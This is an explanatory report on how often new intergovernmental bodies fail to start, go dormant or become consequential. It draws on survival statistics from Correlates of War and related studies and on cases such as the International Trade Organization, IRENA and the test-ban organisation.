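# How often new intergovernmental bodies become consequential or dormant

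## What is an intergovernmental body, and when is it consequential or dormant?

An intergovernmental organisation (IGO) is a standing body that governments create by agreement and run jointly, such as the United Nations, the military alliance NATO or the Universal Postal Union. The oldest is the commission that European states set up in 1815 to manage navigation on the Rhine. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) counted 561 foundings between that year and 2005. These bodies vary widely in how long they last and how much they do. The Universal Postal Union has operated since 1874. The European Commission of the Danube, founded in 1856, had its own ships, police and courts, borrowed on private markets and issued binding rules without asking its members first, but it still disappeared in 1939. Other bodies keep an office open for decades but make no progress on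 the work they were created to do, and some never open an office.

Political scientists have tried to measure how often each of these things happens. Their answers depend heavily on what they agree to count.

### What counts as an IGO

Much of the statistical research draws on Correlates of War, an academic project that began as a study of why wars happen. Its current dataset on these bodies, *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)*, covers 1815 to 2014. Pevehouse and Nordstrom (2003), in *Codebook for Correlates of War 2 International Governmental Organizations Data Set*, count a body as an IGO if it has at least three member states, holds a full ("plenary") session at least once every ten years, and has a headquarters and a permanent secretariat, the staff that runs the body between meetings. The second test is very lenient, since a body that met only in 1990, 2000 and 2010 would pass.

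A bare treaty fails these tests because it sets rules without creating an organisation. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds its parties to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, but it set up no staff or headquarters. Gray (2018) points out in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* that many of the world's roughly 400 preferential trade agreements are also treaties without an organisation.

Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, define an informal body as a high-level association of three or more states that meets repeatedly but has no treaty or secretariat. One example is the G20 of large economies, where the country holding the rotating chair does the administrative work. An emanation is a body created by an existing international organisation rather than directly by states, such as the UN Environment Programme. Correlates of War excludes emanations on the ground that they are not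 independent of their parent organisations. This may make IGOs seem longer-lived than intergovernmental bodies as a whole, since Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites earlier research in which emanations died at a significantly higher rate.

The borders between these types are blurry. Vabulas and Snidal list 149 informal bodies and 235 "close calls". Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), for instance, has a secretariat but no founding treaty. In *Analyzing International Organizations*, Roger and Rowan (2020) count APEC as informal because it lacks a binding treaty, while Vabulas and Snidal exclude any body with a secretariat. By Roger and Rowan's count, informal bodies make up about a third of all operating international organisations, and as many as 30 of them are mistakenly included in the Correlates of War data.

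### From proposal to authority

A new IGO usually starts as one government's proposal. Negotiators agree on a text, and governments sign it. Signing alone seldom binds a state, so each state must then ratify the treaty, which means formally consenting to be bound by it, often after a vote in parliament. Once enough states have ratified, the treaty enters into force. Members can then appoint a head, hire the first staff and agree on a budget. If that goes well, the body begins to produce regular output, such as reports, standards, inspections or loans. Some bodies later acquire authority, the recognised power to take decisions or make judgements that members are expected to follow.

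The African Union went through the early steps quickly, though it had the advantage of replacing an existing organisation. According to African Arguments' *From Non‑Intervention to Non‑Indifference*, states adopted its Constitutive Act on 11 July 2000, the act entered into force on 26 May 2001, and the Union opened on 9 July 2002. Governments later concluded a protocol to amend the act, but the protocol was still not in force when the legal scholar Svicevic examined the Union's powers.

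These steps can happen out of order. Founders sometimes hire interim staff before the treaty takes effect, and they often write large powers into the text years before the body could use them. Informal bodies skip ratification. The G7, for example, grew out of a 1975 summit at Rambouillet that its hosts meant to hold only once.

Under the Correlates of War rules, Pevehouse and Nordstrom generally start recording an organisation in the first year it functions, so a body that governments agreed to create but never staffed does not appear in the data. Survival rates from this source therefore describe organisations that had already begun to function. They would overstate the prospects of an organisation at the point of signature, the stage the World AI Cooperation Organization had reached in Shanghai in July 2026.

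### The possible outcomes

A body that never acquires staff, a budget and regular meetings is never operational. That differs from death, because nothing had begun.

Dead bodies are those that worked for a time and then ended. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni distinguishes five ways for this to happen:

- The founding treaty expires, as that of the European Coal and Steel Community did in 2002.
- The members dissolve the organisation, as they did the Warsaw Pact in 1991.
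- A successor takes over, as the United Nations did from the League of Nations.
- Two organisations merge, or one absorbs the other, as UNESCO absorbed the International Bureau of Education in 1969.
- The body fades away through disuse, which lawyers call desuetude. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni follows the Correlates of War convention and treats more than ten years without any sign of activity as death.

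Nearly half of the deaths in her data are successions or mergers, after which much of the work often continued under another name, so a body that died did not necessarily fail.

A dormant body still exists, with some meetings or staff, but produces little towards its stated purpose. Gray calls such organisations zombies. They can be hard to classify, as the Arab Maghreb Union, an economic agreement among North African states, shows. Gray writes that it went dormant four months after its founding in 1988 but kept convening meetings until 1994, when Libya refused to take over the rotating presidency, that a summit in 2001 failed to revive it, and that in 2012 it met in full for the first time in eighteen years. A researcher who applied the ten-year plenary rule strictly would have recorded the union as dead in 2004, even though it met again in 2012.

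An active body meets regularly and produces output that serves its purpose. Gray counts an organisation as living if it meets at least once a year and makes some progress on its mandate. But a body's purpose can change. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975, achieved little of the trade liberalisation it was meant for, then turned to security in 1990, intervened in Liberia's civil war and won a reputation for peacekeeping. Judged by its founding purpose, it looks dormant, even though it sends troops.

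A consequential body is an active one that can also change what member states do, through authority, money, or information that governments rely on. A body's label can change over time, as with the Danube commission, which was consequential for decades and is now dead.

### Activity, effectiveness and authority

The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, meets, has rules of procedure and adopts annual reports, but it is dormant under the definitions above. Nuclear disarmament is the first item on the agenda it adopted for its 2026 session. In a March 2022 decision, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026), the Conference recognised a "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations. It works by consensus, so a single member can block any decision. In February 2024, UN News's *Deadlock over disarmament ‘not acceptable’* quoted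 Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that the Conference delivers "no meaningful disarmament, year after year", though he also recalled its historic role in drafting major agreements.

Effectiveness is harder to define than activity. Researchers often judge an arrangement by whether it solves the problem that led governments to set it up. *The politics of IO performance* (Gutner and Thompson, 2010) distinguishes this from performance, which covers both an organisation's results and the skill and effort behind them. Results depend partly on how hard the task is, so a capable organisation can fail and a mediocre one can succeed. Observers also disagree about what a good result would be. Whaling and non-whaling countries, for example, hold opposite views of how well the International Whaling Commission does. The term "consequential" avoids some of this disagreement, because it requires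 only that a body can change what states do, whether or not the change is welcome or sufficient.

*The International Authority Database* (Zürn, Tokhi and Binder, 2021) argues that authority requires both autonomy from individual member states and decisions that bind them. It multiplies the two, so a body that entirely lacks either scores zero. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has considerable autonomy, but its recommendations bind nobody. NATO's decisions bind its members, but every member must agree to them first. Neither has much authority by this measure, yet few people would call either inconsequential, because governments rely on the climate panel's assessments and plan their defence around NATO. A count of authoritative bodies will therefore miss some consequential ones.

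It will also count powers that exist only on paper. Hooghe and Marks (2017), in *How We Apply the Coding Scheme*, score organisations on their written rules, as Zürn and colleagues do, because outsiders can check a treaty far more easily than they can observe influence. Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases such as war crimes. Gueldich, in *Reflecting on 25 years of the African Union Constitutive Act*, stresses that the Union needs no invitation. Few international organisations have a comparable right, but *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* (Afronomicslaw, 2022) reports that the Union had never used it as of August 2022. The Union is far from dormant, since it has run a long military mission in Somalia, but Article 4(h) is a very poor guide to its conduct.

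### Base rates, hazards and unfinished lives

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which something happened. Suppose governments founded 40 river commissions and 10 closed within twenty years. The base rate of closure within twenty years is 10 in 40, or 25%, and a forecaster who knew nothing else about a new river commission would start from that estimate.

The 40 commissions are the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster chose as comparable, but the forecaster could have chosen a different set. Suppose 16 of the commissions had their own staff and 2 of those closed, while the other 24 borrowed staff from ministries and 8 of those closed. The estimated chance of closure is then 12.5% for a commission with its own staff and 33% for one without. The narrower class fits the new case better, but the 12.5% is based on only two closures. Roger and Rowan encountered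 this problem in practice when they repeated three published studies of international organisations with informal bodies included. The effects differed between formal and informal bodies, and some conflicted with existing theory.

Researchers use the hazard rate to show when closures happened, which a twenty-year base rate does not. The hazard rate is the chance that a body still existing at a given age ends in the next short period, typically a year. If 50 commissions reach age ten and 2 close before age eleven, the hazard rate at age ten is 2 in 50, or 4%, however many were founded.

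Yearly hazards compound because each year's rate applies only to the bodies that remain. At a steady 3% a year, about 54% of bodies survive twenty years (0.97^20), so 46% have gone, rather than the 60% that adding the yearly rates would give. A hazard ratio of 2 between two kinds of body means that one has twice the yearly hazard of the other, such as 6% against 3%. Doubling the hazard less than doubles the share that have gone after twenty years, which is about 71% for the riskier kind and 46% for the other.

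A case is censored when a study ends before its fate is known. Suppose ten bodies began work in 2000 and a researcher stopped watching them in 2020. Four had closed, at an average age of 8 years, and six were still running. The 8-year average understates how long such bodies last. Even if all six survivors closed the day after the study ended, the average for all ten would be about 15 years, and the survivors may well last much longer. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that, in her own data too, averaging the ages of dead IGOs can't give the life expectancy of an IGO, because those alive today could go on for centuries. She uses survival analysis, which counts each living body as at risk of closing up to the last year of observation and makes no guess about what comes after.

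### Why there is no single success rate

The share of new bodies that succeed depends on which stage the count starts from and what qualifies as success. In another invented history, governments sign 60 of 100 proposals, 45 enter into force, and 40 hire staff. Ten years later, 34 bodies still exist, of which 22 are active, and 8 of those are consequential. The success rate is 8% if it means consequential bodies as a share of proposals, and about 65% if it means active bodies as a share of those that still exist.

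| Starting point | Still existing after ten years | Active | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 proposals | 34% | 22% | 8% |
| 60 signed agreements | 57% | 37% | 13% |
| 45 agreements in force | 76% | 49% | 18% |
| 40 bodies with staff | 85% | 55% | 20% |

For the same history, 8% and 85% can both be correct, depending on the definition used. The figure also depends on the date of the count. If ten more bodies close over the following twenty years, the 85% falls to 60% under the same definition.

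The answer can also depend on the unit of counting. Some researchers count organisation-years, so a body is counted once for each year it exists. Suppose one body stays active for 40 years while four others are each dormant for 5 years and then close. Two thirds of the organisation-years (40 of 60) are active, even though only one of the five bodies was ever active.

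## How often does a signed founding agreement fail to produce a working body?

Nobody appears to have measured this for founding agreements alone. The closest figures cover multilateral treaties of every kind, about a fifth of which were not in force in two old snapshots. That is at best a rough guide to how many bodies fail to start, because some of the treaties were too new to have taken effect, and governments sometimes build a working body around a treaty that never does.

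### From signature to operation

Ratifying a signed agreement can be slow even when nobody objects. According to the Union of International Associations' *Limited acceptance of international treaties*, ratification in many developing countries depends on the one delegate who attended the negotiations. That person has to win over a minister, then the finance ministry and the cabinet, then parliament and the head of state.

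Negotiators specify in a founding treaty how much ratification it needs to take effect. The simplest condition is a minimum number of ratifications. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA)*, that agency's founding treaty was to take effect thirty days after the 25th ratification. Other treaties set the condition by financial contribution. The United Nations' *Agreement Establishing the Bank for Economic Cooperation and Development*, the official record for a proposed Middle East and North Africa bank, requires ratification by states holding at least 65% of the planned capital.

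A treaty can also name the states that must ratify. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, takes effect 180 days after 44 listed states have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that these were the members of the Conference on Disarmament with nuclear power or research reactors. A list like this ensures that a body won't open without the states it most needs, but it gives each of them a veto. If a treaty instead requires only a low number of ratifications, the body may open without those states.

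Governments have two common ways to avoid waiting for a new treaty to enter into force. One is provisional application, in which states agree to follow a treaty before it is in force. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 29 March 1996* (1996) did this for the 1994 agreement on tropical timber. Members of an existing organisation can also extend the old treaty until its replacement is ready. Governments adopted the next timber agreement in January 2006, and the United Nations' *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006* dates its definitive entry into force to December 2011. United Nations records show that the members extended the 1994 agreement in the meantime, so the delay of almost six years did not leave them without a treaty.

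The other way is for the signatories to set up a preparatory commission, an interim body that gets the organisation ready. The commission may be a committee that meets twice or an institution with hundreds of employees.

### How many treaties take effect, and how quickly

The Union of International Associations reports that 41 of the 179 multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General (23%) had not entered into force by June 1968. Of the 53 treaties deposited with the Organization of American States, 10 (19%) had not entered into force by July 1984. Both counts group treaties adopted the year before with ones that governments had abandoned decades earlier, so they overstate permanent failure within their samples. They also mix treaties that create organisations with treaties that only set rules.

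Figures on delay cover only treaties that eventually took effect. Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* found a median of 3.56 years for 29 intellectual-property treaties and 1.86 years for 21 other agreements. The means were higher, at 4.13 and 3.42 years, because a few slow treaties pull an average up. A more recent agreement, on marine life in the high seas, falls between the two medians. States adopted it in June 2023, and its entry into force was set for 17 January 2026, about two years and seven months later (United Nations, 2025).

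Larger datasets exist, but they don't measure how often signed founding agreements fail to produce a working body. *Regional patterns of multilateral treaty cooperation* covers 179 states and 245 agreements deposited with the UN between 1945 and 2018. It measures how readily each state commits itself, and it does not separate founding treaties from the rest.

Treaty depositaries keep the official texts of founding agreements and record ratifications, so a rough count is possible. The table below draws on the African Union's *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters*, which gives the dates of adoption and entry into force. The table includes every listed agreement that creates a separately named organisation and was adopted by the end of 2010, so each has had at least fifteen years to take effect. It leaves out the Union's courts, parliament, security council and law commission,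 along with cooperation programmes and revised texts.

| Organisation | Adopted | In force | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization of African Unity | May 1963 | May 1963 | 0 |
| African Civil Aviation Commission | January 1969 | March 1972 | 3.2 |
| Association of African Trade Promotion Organizations | January 1974 | March 2012 | 38.2 |
| African Centre for Fertilizer Development | July 1985 | No date | – |
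| African Rehabilitation Institute | July 1985 | December 1991 | 6.4 |
| African Economic Community | June 1991 | May 1994 | 2.9 |
| African Union | July 2000 | May 2001 | 0.9 |
| African Energy Commission | July 2001 | December 2006 | 5.4 |
| African Investment Bank | June 2009 | No date | – |

Two of the nine agreements (22%) have not taken effect. The median delay among the other seven is 3.2 years. Including the two unfinished cases, which must be counted as longer than the median, raises it to 5.4 years. The same censoring problem probably makes other published delays too short as well.

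Nine cases from one continent can't support a precise rate. Moving the cutoff to the end of 2014 adds the African Risk Capacity Agency and the African Monetary Fund, neither of which has an entry date, and raises the share to 4 in 11. The records are also imperfect. UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa, gives 2010 instead of 2012 for the trade promotion association and October 1965 for the Organization of African Unity, though neither change would alter the medians. A blank can be out of date, as it is for the African Medicines Agency, whose treaty took effect in 2021. The dates also don't show whether a body was working.

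### Four founding agreements

#### The International Trade Organization

The International Trade Organization (ITO) was meant to supervise common rules for world trade. In March 1948, 53 of the 56 eligible countries signed the final act of its founding conference in Havana. *International Trade Organization*, a notice in the journal *International Organization*, reports that 27 ratifications were needed at first, and 20 after a year. If there were still too few by the end of September 1949, the countries that had ratified would meet to decide on what terms to go ahead.

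The lower threshold did not bring the charter into force. A later notice, *International Trade Organization* (1949), reports that by April 1949 Australia had ratified on condition that the United States and Britain put the charter into effect, and that other countries were waiting for the United States. Truman (1949) asked Congress that month to authorise American membership, but it never did.

Toye, in *The International Trade Organization*, attributes the ITO's failure mainly to American domestic politics. Protectionists thought the ITO would infringe American sovereignty, while business groups that favoured freer trade objected to the charter's many exemptions. American negotiators at Havana had granted some of these exemptions to poorer countries, including wider freedom to use import quotas to protect new industries. These concessions helped to secure 53 signatures but made American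 ratification harder, and the other signatories were waiting for the United States to ratify first.

Clair Wilcox, one of the American negotiators, privately told advisers that the charter would restrain other countries far more than the United States. The administration couldn't use this argument openly, because although it might have persuaded Americans, it would have alienated governments that still had to ratify. The Korean War then took up congressional time, and in December 1950 the administration gave up on the charter. Britain followed in February 1951, as The Press's *Trade Charter Discarded* (1951) reported.

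The International Trade Organization (ITO) never opened, but part of the plan for it survived. Negotiators had designed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) as a stopgap until the ITO opened, and it governed world trade until the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995. According to the United Nations' *Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization (ICITO)*, the commission that was supposed to prepare for the ITO served as GATT's secretariat from 1948. It had worked for almost 47 years when its staff and assets passed to the WTO under the *Agreement on the Transfer of Assets, Liabilities, Records, Staff and Functions* (1995).

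#### The maritime organisation

Governments meeting in Geneva adopted a convention for a maritime organisation on 6 March 1948, less than three weeks before the Havana conference ended. The convention entered into force on 17 March 1958, according to IMO's *Convention on the International Maritime Organization*. *Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1958), which used the body's original name, reports that Japan's ratification brought the number of parties to the required 21. A twelve-member preparatory committee had held two sessions in 1948 and planned to meet again in the spring of 1958.

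The International Maritime Organization, through which governments now write the global rules for shipping, held its first meeting in London on 6 January 1959, nearly eleven years after its convention was adopted (NafsGreen, *IMO 70th anniversary*, 2018). According to *The Curriculum of Imco*, there was suspicion among its members from the start, and Greece withdrew. An observer in 1957 could reasonably have classed it with the ITO.

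#### The International Renewable Energy Agency

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) started much faster. Governments signed its statute in Bonn on 26 January 2009, and it entered into force just over 17 months later, on 8 July 2010. The agency had 75 founding members (IRENA 2010). By the time the statute took effect, 147 countries and the European Union had signed it and 29 members had ratified it. The agency already had an interim director-general by then, and in June 2009 members had chosen Abu Dhabi for its headquarters.

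IRENA's interim director-general, Hélène Pelosse, called the ratification of its founding treaty "the fastest ever witnessed for such a process" (IRENA, 2010). That is wrong if she meant founding treaties in general. The African Union's treaty took less than eleven months, and the Caribbean Development Bank's took only 100 days, from signing on 18 October 1969 to entry into force on 26 January 1970 (United Nations, *Agreement establishing the Caribbean Development Bank*).

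IRENA's low ratification threshold helped it come into being when only about a fifth of its signatories had ratified. If it had needed a majority of them, as the ITO did at first, it would have required 75 ratifications and fallen far short.

#### The nuclear test ban organisation

The test-ban treaty has many more ratifications than IRENA's statute had, but it is still not in force, according to the United Nations' *Treaties Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026). Negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament ended in August 1996 without the unanimity its rules required. States then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). New Era's *Floyd reappointed as CTBTO executive secretary* reports 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, but nine of the 44 states that must ratify the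 treaty before it can enter into force have not done so.

Egypt and Israel are two of the nine. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports that Egypt objects to treating all the required states as if their circumstances were the same. Israel wants a stronger monitoring system in the Middle East before it ratifies. These positions are hard to change through general appeals for ratification, since nearly every other state has already ratified.

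The signatories established a Preparatory Commission on 19 November 1996, ten weeks after the General Assembly vote, without waiting for the nine (CTBTO 2025). The commission, which uses the initials of the future organisation (CTBTO), is building the system for detecting nuclear explosions. It had 340 staff from 92 countries in July 2025 (CTBTO 2025). CTBTO's *The Organization* gives a 2026 budget of $139.31 million, mostly from payments that members owe under an agreed scale.

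That makes the CTBTO a working body by any ordinary standard, although a count of treaties in force would record it as a failure. CTBTO (2026) reports that members approved a budget with no nominal growth for 2026 and 2027, which puts some pressure on its funding, but that only 5% of its posts were vacant.

### What the datasets leave out

Correlates of War generally leaves out the years before a body functions, so its data omit the ITO entirely and the maritime organisation's ten-year wait. Depositary lists include more of the failures. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General* (2026) still lists the ITO's charter, marked with an asterisk as terminated, and the agreement for the Middle East and North Africa bank. But these lists start from finished texts, so they omit proposals that governments never turned into a treaty.

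To apply a survival rate from these datasets to a newly signed agreement, a forecaster has to multiply the rate by the chance that the body starts at all. If 80% of signed agreements produce a working body, and 70% of the working bodies in a dataset last for a given period, a newly signed agreement has a 56% chance (0.8 × 0.7) of producing a body that lasts that long. The same correction applies to rates of activity and authority.

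A forecaster could reasonably assume that 10% to 25% of signed founding agreements never produce a body. This range is a judgement based on little evidence. The upper end is close to the share of treaties not in force in the old UN count and the African table. The lower end allows for treaties that enter into force late and for bodies that work without a treaty in force. The estimate should be higher for an agreement that depends on a few reluctant governments.

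Studying only bodies that opened can also distort the search for early warning signs. If dependence on one powerful state prevents many bodies from opening, the ones that open despite it will tend to have had that state's support. The dependence could then look harmless in a dataset of working bodies.

### The number of ratifications and who ratifies

The total number of ratifications is easy to track, but it is a weak indicator. IRENA needed 25 and had them in under seventeen months. The agreement to create a think tank for landlocked developing countries needed only ten, but it took seven years to enter into force, from September 2010 to October 2017, according to the United Nations' *Multilateral Agreement for the Establishment of an International Think Tank*. In Knowledge Ecology International's figures, the intellectual-property treaties required a median of five ratifications and the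 faster group required twenty. High thresholds probably don't speed up ratification. Negotiators may choose them when they expect many governments to ratify quickly.

A more useful test is whether the states the body can't do without have ratified. For the ITO this was the United States, and Australia's conditional ratification already showed this in early 1949, well before the US administration gave up on the ITO. The Middle East and North Africa bank had a similar problem. Nine states signed its agreement and three ratified: Japan, the Netherlands and Italy, the last of them in 1999. Of the seven prospective members from the region, only Jordan signed and none ratified. The United States signed in 1996 but did not ratify.

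Still, a body can operate without an important state. The maritime organisation opened despite the withdrawal of Greece, a major shipping country. The test-ban commission has operated for thirty years without all the ratifications its treaty requires, because the other signatories were willing to pay for it. Which states ratify therefore seems to predict whether a treaty will take effect better than whether a staffed body will exist. An early decision to fund a preparatory commission may be a better sign that a staffed body will exist, but these cases are too few to test that properly, and they were chosen for contrast.

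Ratification is an even weaker sign that a treaty will change what governments do. A meta-analysis of treaty research, presented by Democracy Without Borders, found that studies of the longer-term legal effects of ratification reported much smaller effects than other studies. Studies of entry into force found no effect. The research looked at the effects of treaties, not the survival of organisations, but it gives little reason to expect a new body to be consequential just because its founding agreement has taken effect.

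## How many bodies die, and how soon?

Governments founded 561 intergovernmental organisations between 1815 and 2005, and 218 of them (39%) no longer existed in 2015. Only about 8% of the bodies ended within ten years of their founding, and at least 20% ended within twenty. About a fifth of the bodies ended without another organisation formally taking over.

### The main dataset

These figures come from Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who started from a version of the Correlates of War list with 528 bodies, 34% of them dead. She removed twelve entries that did not meet the definition of an IGO and added 43 that were missing. She then used yearbooks, treaty collections and the organisations' own websites to trace what had happened to each body.

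She also recorded how each body ended:

| How the body ended | Number | Share of all 561 bodies |
|---|---|---|
| A successor replaced it | 61 | 11% |
| Members dissolved it | 58 | 10% |
| It faded away through disuse (desuetude) | 48 | 9% |
| It merged with or joined another body | 40 | 7% |
| Its treaty expired | 4 | 1% |
| Unknown | 6 | 1% |

The counts add up to 217, one short of her total. Most of these bodies ended because their members explicitly decided to end them. Organisations have almost never ended because a time limit in their founding treaty expired.

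The 39% of IGOs that died had lasted 23 years on average. Of these, 22% died within ten years of founding and 51% within twenty, so about 20% of all IGOs died within twenty years.

### The first twenty years

In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 47 of 561 bodies (8.4%) died within ten years of founding. She does not report this percentage, but it can be calculated from her counts. Censoring barely affects it, because the youngest bodies date from 2005 and she recorded their fate in 2015, so she could follow every body for about ten years.

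About 111 of the 561 bodies, or just under 20%, died within twenty years (51% of the 218 that died). This is a minimum, because the data cover only the first fifteen years of a body that began in 2000. The true figure is probably not much higher. If 50 of the 561 bodies had begun after 1995, leaving them out would raise the share to 22% at most (111 out of 511).

By the same numbers, about 64 of the 514 bodies that survived their first ten years died in the next ten, or roughly 12%. Bodies therefore seem more likely to die in their second decade than in their first.

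That complicates the usual account, in which young organisations are fragile. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that survival falls fastest over the first three decades, then more slowly, and levels off at around fifty years, a pattern she calls a "perilous youth". Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, found a similar pattern in a smaller sample and linked it to earlier research on "infant mortality". The risk seems to be concentrated in the first thirty years, but "infant" is misleading if it suggests that a body is safe after its first few years.

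Debre and Dijkstra also estimate a median survival time of about 65 years, so half of the bodies would have ended in some way by that age. The average age at death, 23, is lower because it excludes bodies that still exist. If the risk of ending were the same every year, a median of 65 years would imply that 10% of bodies were gone after ten years and 19% after twenty, close to the 8% and 20% derived above from the larger dataset. However, the two sources are not independent, since both build on Correlates of War.

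### Deaths that take ten years to appear

Formal endings appear in the data at once, but a disused body counts as dead only after ten years without activity. A body last active in 2008 therefore still counts as alive in a dataset that closes in 2015, so death rates for the most recent decade are too low.

The rule could also make bodies seem to die later than they did. If a body stops all activity in its fourth year, a researcher might date its death to the fourteenth, when the ten years are up, and so count it in the second decade instead of the first. Disuse accounts for 22% of all deaths, which would be about 14 of the 64 deaths in the second decade. If those 14 belonged in the first decade, the ten-year death rate would be 11% instead of 8%, and the two decades would look about equally risky. A forecaster could reasonably use 8% to 11% for the first ten years.

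The Arab Maghreb Union shows how hard it can be to tell whether and when a body has died. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, counted the union as dead because it had not held a full meeting since 2007, although it still had a working secretariat. The union is still alive in the Correlates of War data because they end in 2014. Gray, however, has the union resuming its activities in 2012, which would put the death several years later.

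### War and calm

The long-run averages combine very different periods. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 29% of existing bodies died in the 1940s, 5% in the 1980s, 18% in the 1990s and 8% in the 2000s. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *What kills international organisations?*, regrouped a slightly revised version of the data around major upheavals and gave separate figures for young bodies. These are her results for the periods that lasted roughly ten years:

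| Period | Share of all bodies that died, per decade | Share of bodies under ten years old that died |
|---|---|---|
| 1914–1923 | 35% | 35% |
| 1929–1938 | 22% | 26% |
| 1939–1949 | 27% | 55% |
| 1968–1978 | 8% | 15% |
| 1979–1988 | 6% | 5% |
| 1989–1998 | 18% | 10% |

She concludes that being young is more dangerous for a body in turbulent times. The Second World War fits that conclusion well, although only 62 IGOs existed in 1939, so the 55% must be based on a small number of young ones. The end of the Cold War does not fit, because young bodies died less often than the rest in those years. This may be because the upheaval hit institutions that the Soviet Union had built decades earlier, such as the Warsaw Pact, which was 36 years old when it ended.

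For a body that starts work now, the last two rows are probably a better guide than the two-century average. They suggest that 5% to 10% of young bodies die in a decade without a world war. This roughly agrees with the 8% derived above, although it follows bodies of any age under ten instead of tracking each from the year it began. A forecaster who expects a war between major powers would need a much higher estimate.

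No later figures are available for young bodies. For bodies of all ages, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni gives a death rate of 6% per decade between 1999 and 2016, which is too low because of the ten-year rule.

### Does replacement count as death?

In 1961 the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which had helped run post-war reconstruction, became the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It kept its Paris headquarters and most of its members. Debre and Dijkstra argue that the older organisation should not be called dead, and they distinguish three outcomes. A body is replaced if its work passes to a new organisation, integrated if its work passes to an existing one, and dead only if neither happens.

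They applied this to 150 bodies from the Correlates of War list, chosen at random within each policy field and region, plus a few prominent ones, such as the UN, that the draw had missed. In 2014, 89 of the 150 were alive, 36 were dead, 16 had been replaced and 9 had been integrated. The share that had died is 24% by their definition, 35% if replacement counts as death, and 41% if integration counts too.

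*Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) reports that 200 of the 534 bodies in the current Correlates of War data have ended in some way. Dijkstra and Debre put the number at 140 when they leave out bodies that were replaced or integrated into others.

| Source | Bodies | Ended in any way | Ended without a formal successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 | 218 (39%) | 110 (20%) |
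| Correlates of War, current version | 534 | 200 (37%) | 140 (26%) |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 | 61 (41%) | 36 (24%) |

The sources agree closely on how many bodies have ended but less closely on how many of those had no successor, partly because researchers classify the same case differently. Dijkstra and colleagues found that the two larger datasets disagree on a fifth of the bodies that ended. For example, Correlates of War lists the International Office of Public Hygiene, which closed in 1946, as dead, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's dataset lists it as replaced. The constitution of the World Health Organization does not mention the office, but the conference that adopted the constitution also adopted a protocol, on the same day, that transferred the office's duties to the new organization.

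A body that ends without a formal successor may still pass on its functions, assets or design. Dijkstra and colleagues traced what happened to 26 major organisations after they ended. Other institutions fully replaced nine of them and took over some of the functions or assets of another twelve, while the remaining five disappeared entirely. The Western European Union, a defence organisation that closed in 2011, had no legal successor, but the European Union took over two of its agencies and modelled its own security institutions on it.

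The 8% and 20% derived earlier are the right starting point for estimating whether a new body will cease to exist as a separate organisation within ten or twenty years. The chance that it will end with no formal successor should be about half as large, or 4% and 10%. This assumes that young bodies have successors as often as old ones do, which none of these studies tests.

### Major organisations

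A count of all IGOs gives the International Wool Study Group the same weight as the League of Nations. To find out how often the important ones die, Dijkstra and Debre classed a body as major if at least half of the world's states had belonged to it at some point, if it had strong powers such as a court to settle disputes, or if it had at least 50 staff. That gave 153 major bodies and 381 minor ones.

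Correlates of War lists 16 of the major bodies (10%) as dead, compared with 33% of the minor ones. None of the eleven bodies that met all three conditions had died. Dijkstra and Debre then checked the records by hand and added five more deaths, but the 10% they report counts only the original 16. Counting all 21 would raise it to about 14%, still less than half the rate for minor bodies.

Some of this difference may come from the definition of "major". An organisation that lasts a century has more time to attract half the world's states than one that closes after five years, so a large membership partly results from survival. Debre and Dijkstra point instead to the size of the secretariat, which in most bodies stays either above or below 50 staff throughout their lives.

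The list of 21 is also uncertain. It includes a commission against pollution in the river Moselle that, according to a note in the paper, still exists and has a secretariat in Trier. The paper gives the true number only as between one and two dozen.

Major organisations that die tend to do so late. From the dates that Dijkstra and Debre give, the 21 lasted 33 years on average, against 23 for dead IGOs in general. Only one ended within ten years. The causes vary:

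- Six closed after the Second World War to make way for the UN and its agencies.
- Three lost their purpose as the power at their centre declined. Two of these were Soviet-led and one belonged to the Commonwealth.
- Three had a mandate that expired or that they had largely fulfilled.
- Two lost out to competing organisations, and members privatised two more.
- Mismanagement, a war in the host country and a quarrel between two members account for one each.

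The authors give no cause for the other two, one of which is the Moselle commission.

The International Refugee Organization was the one that ended within ten years. Governments set it up in 1946 as a temporary agency for about 1.5 million displaced people in Europe. It was very large for its time, with nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949. The United States paid more than half of its budget and wanted it closed once the European problem had eased. Its main assets were refugee camps in Europe, which were of little use to refugees elsewhere, and Dijkstra and Debre found little sign that its staff fought to keep it open. It closed in 1952. By then governments had created the UN High Commissioner for Refugees, which started with far less money and a narrower role but later became the main global body for refugees.

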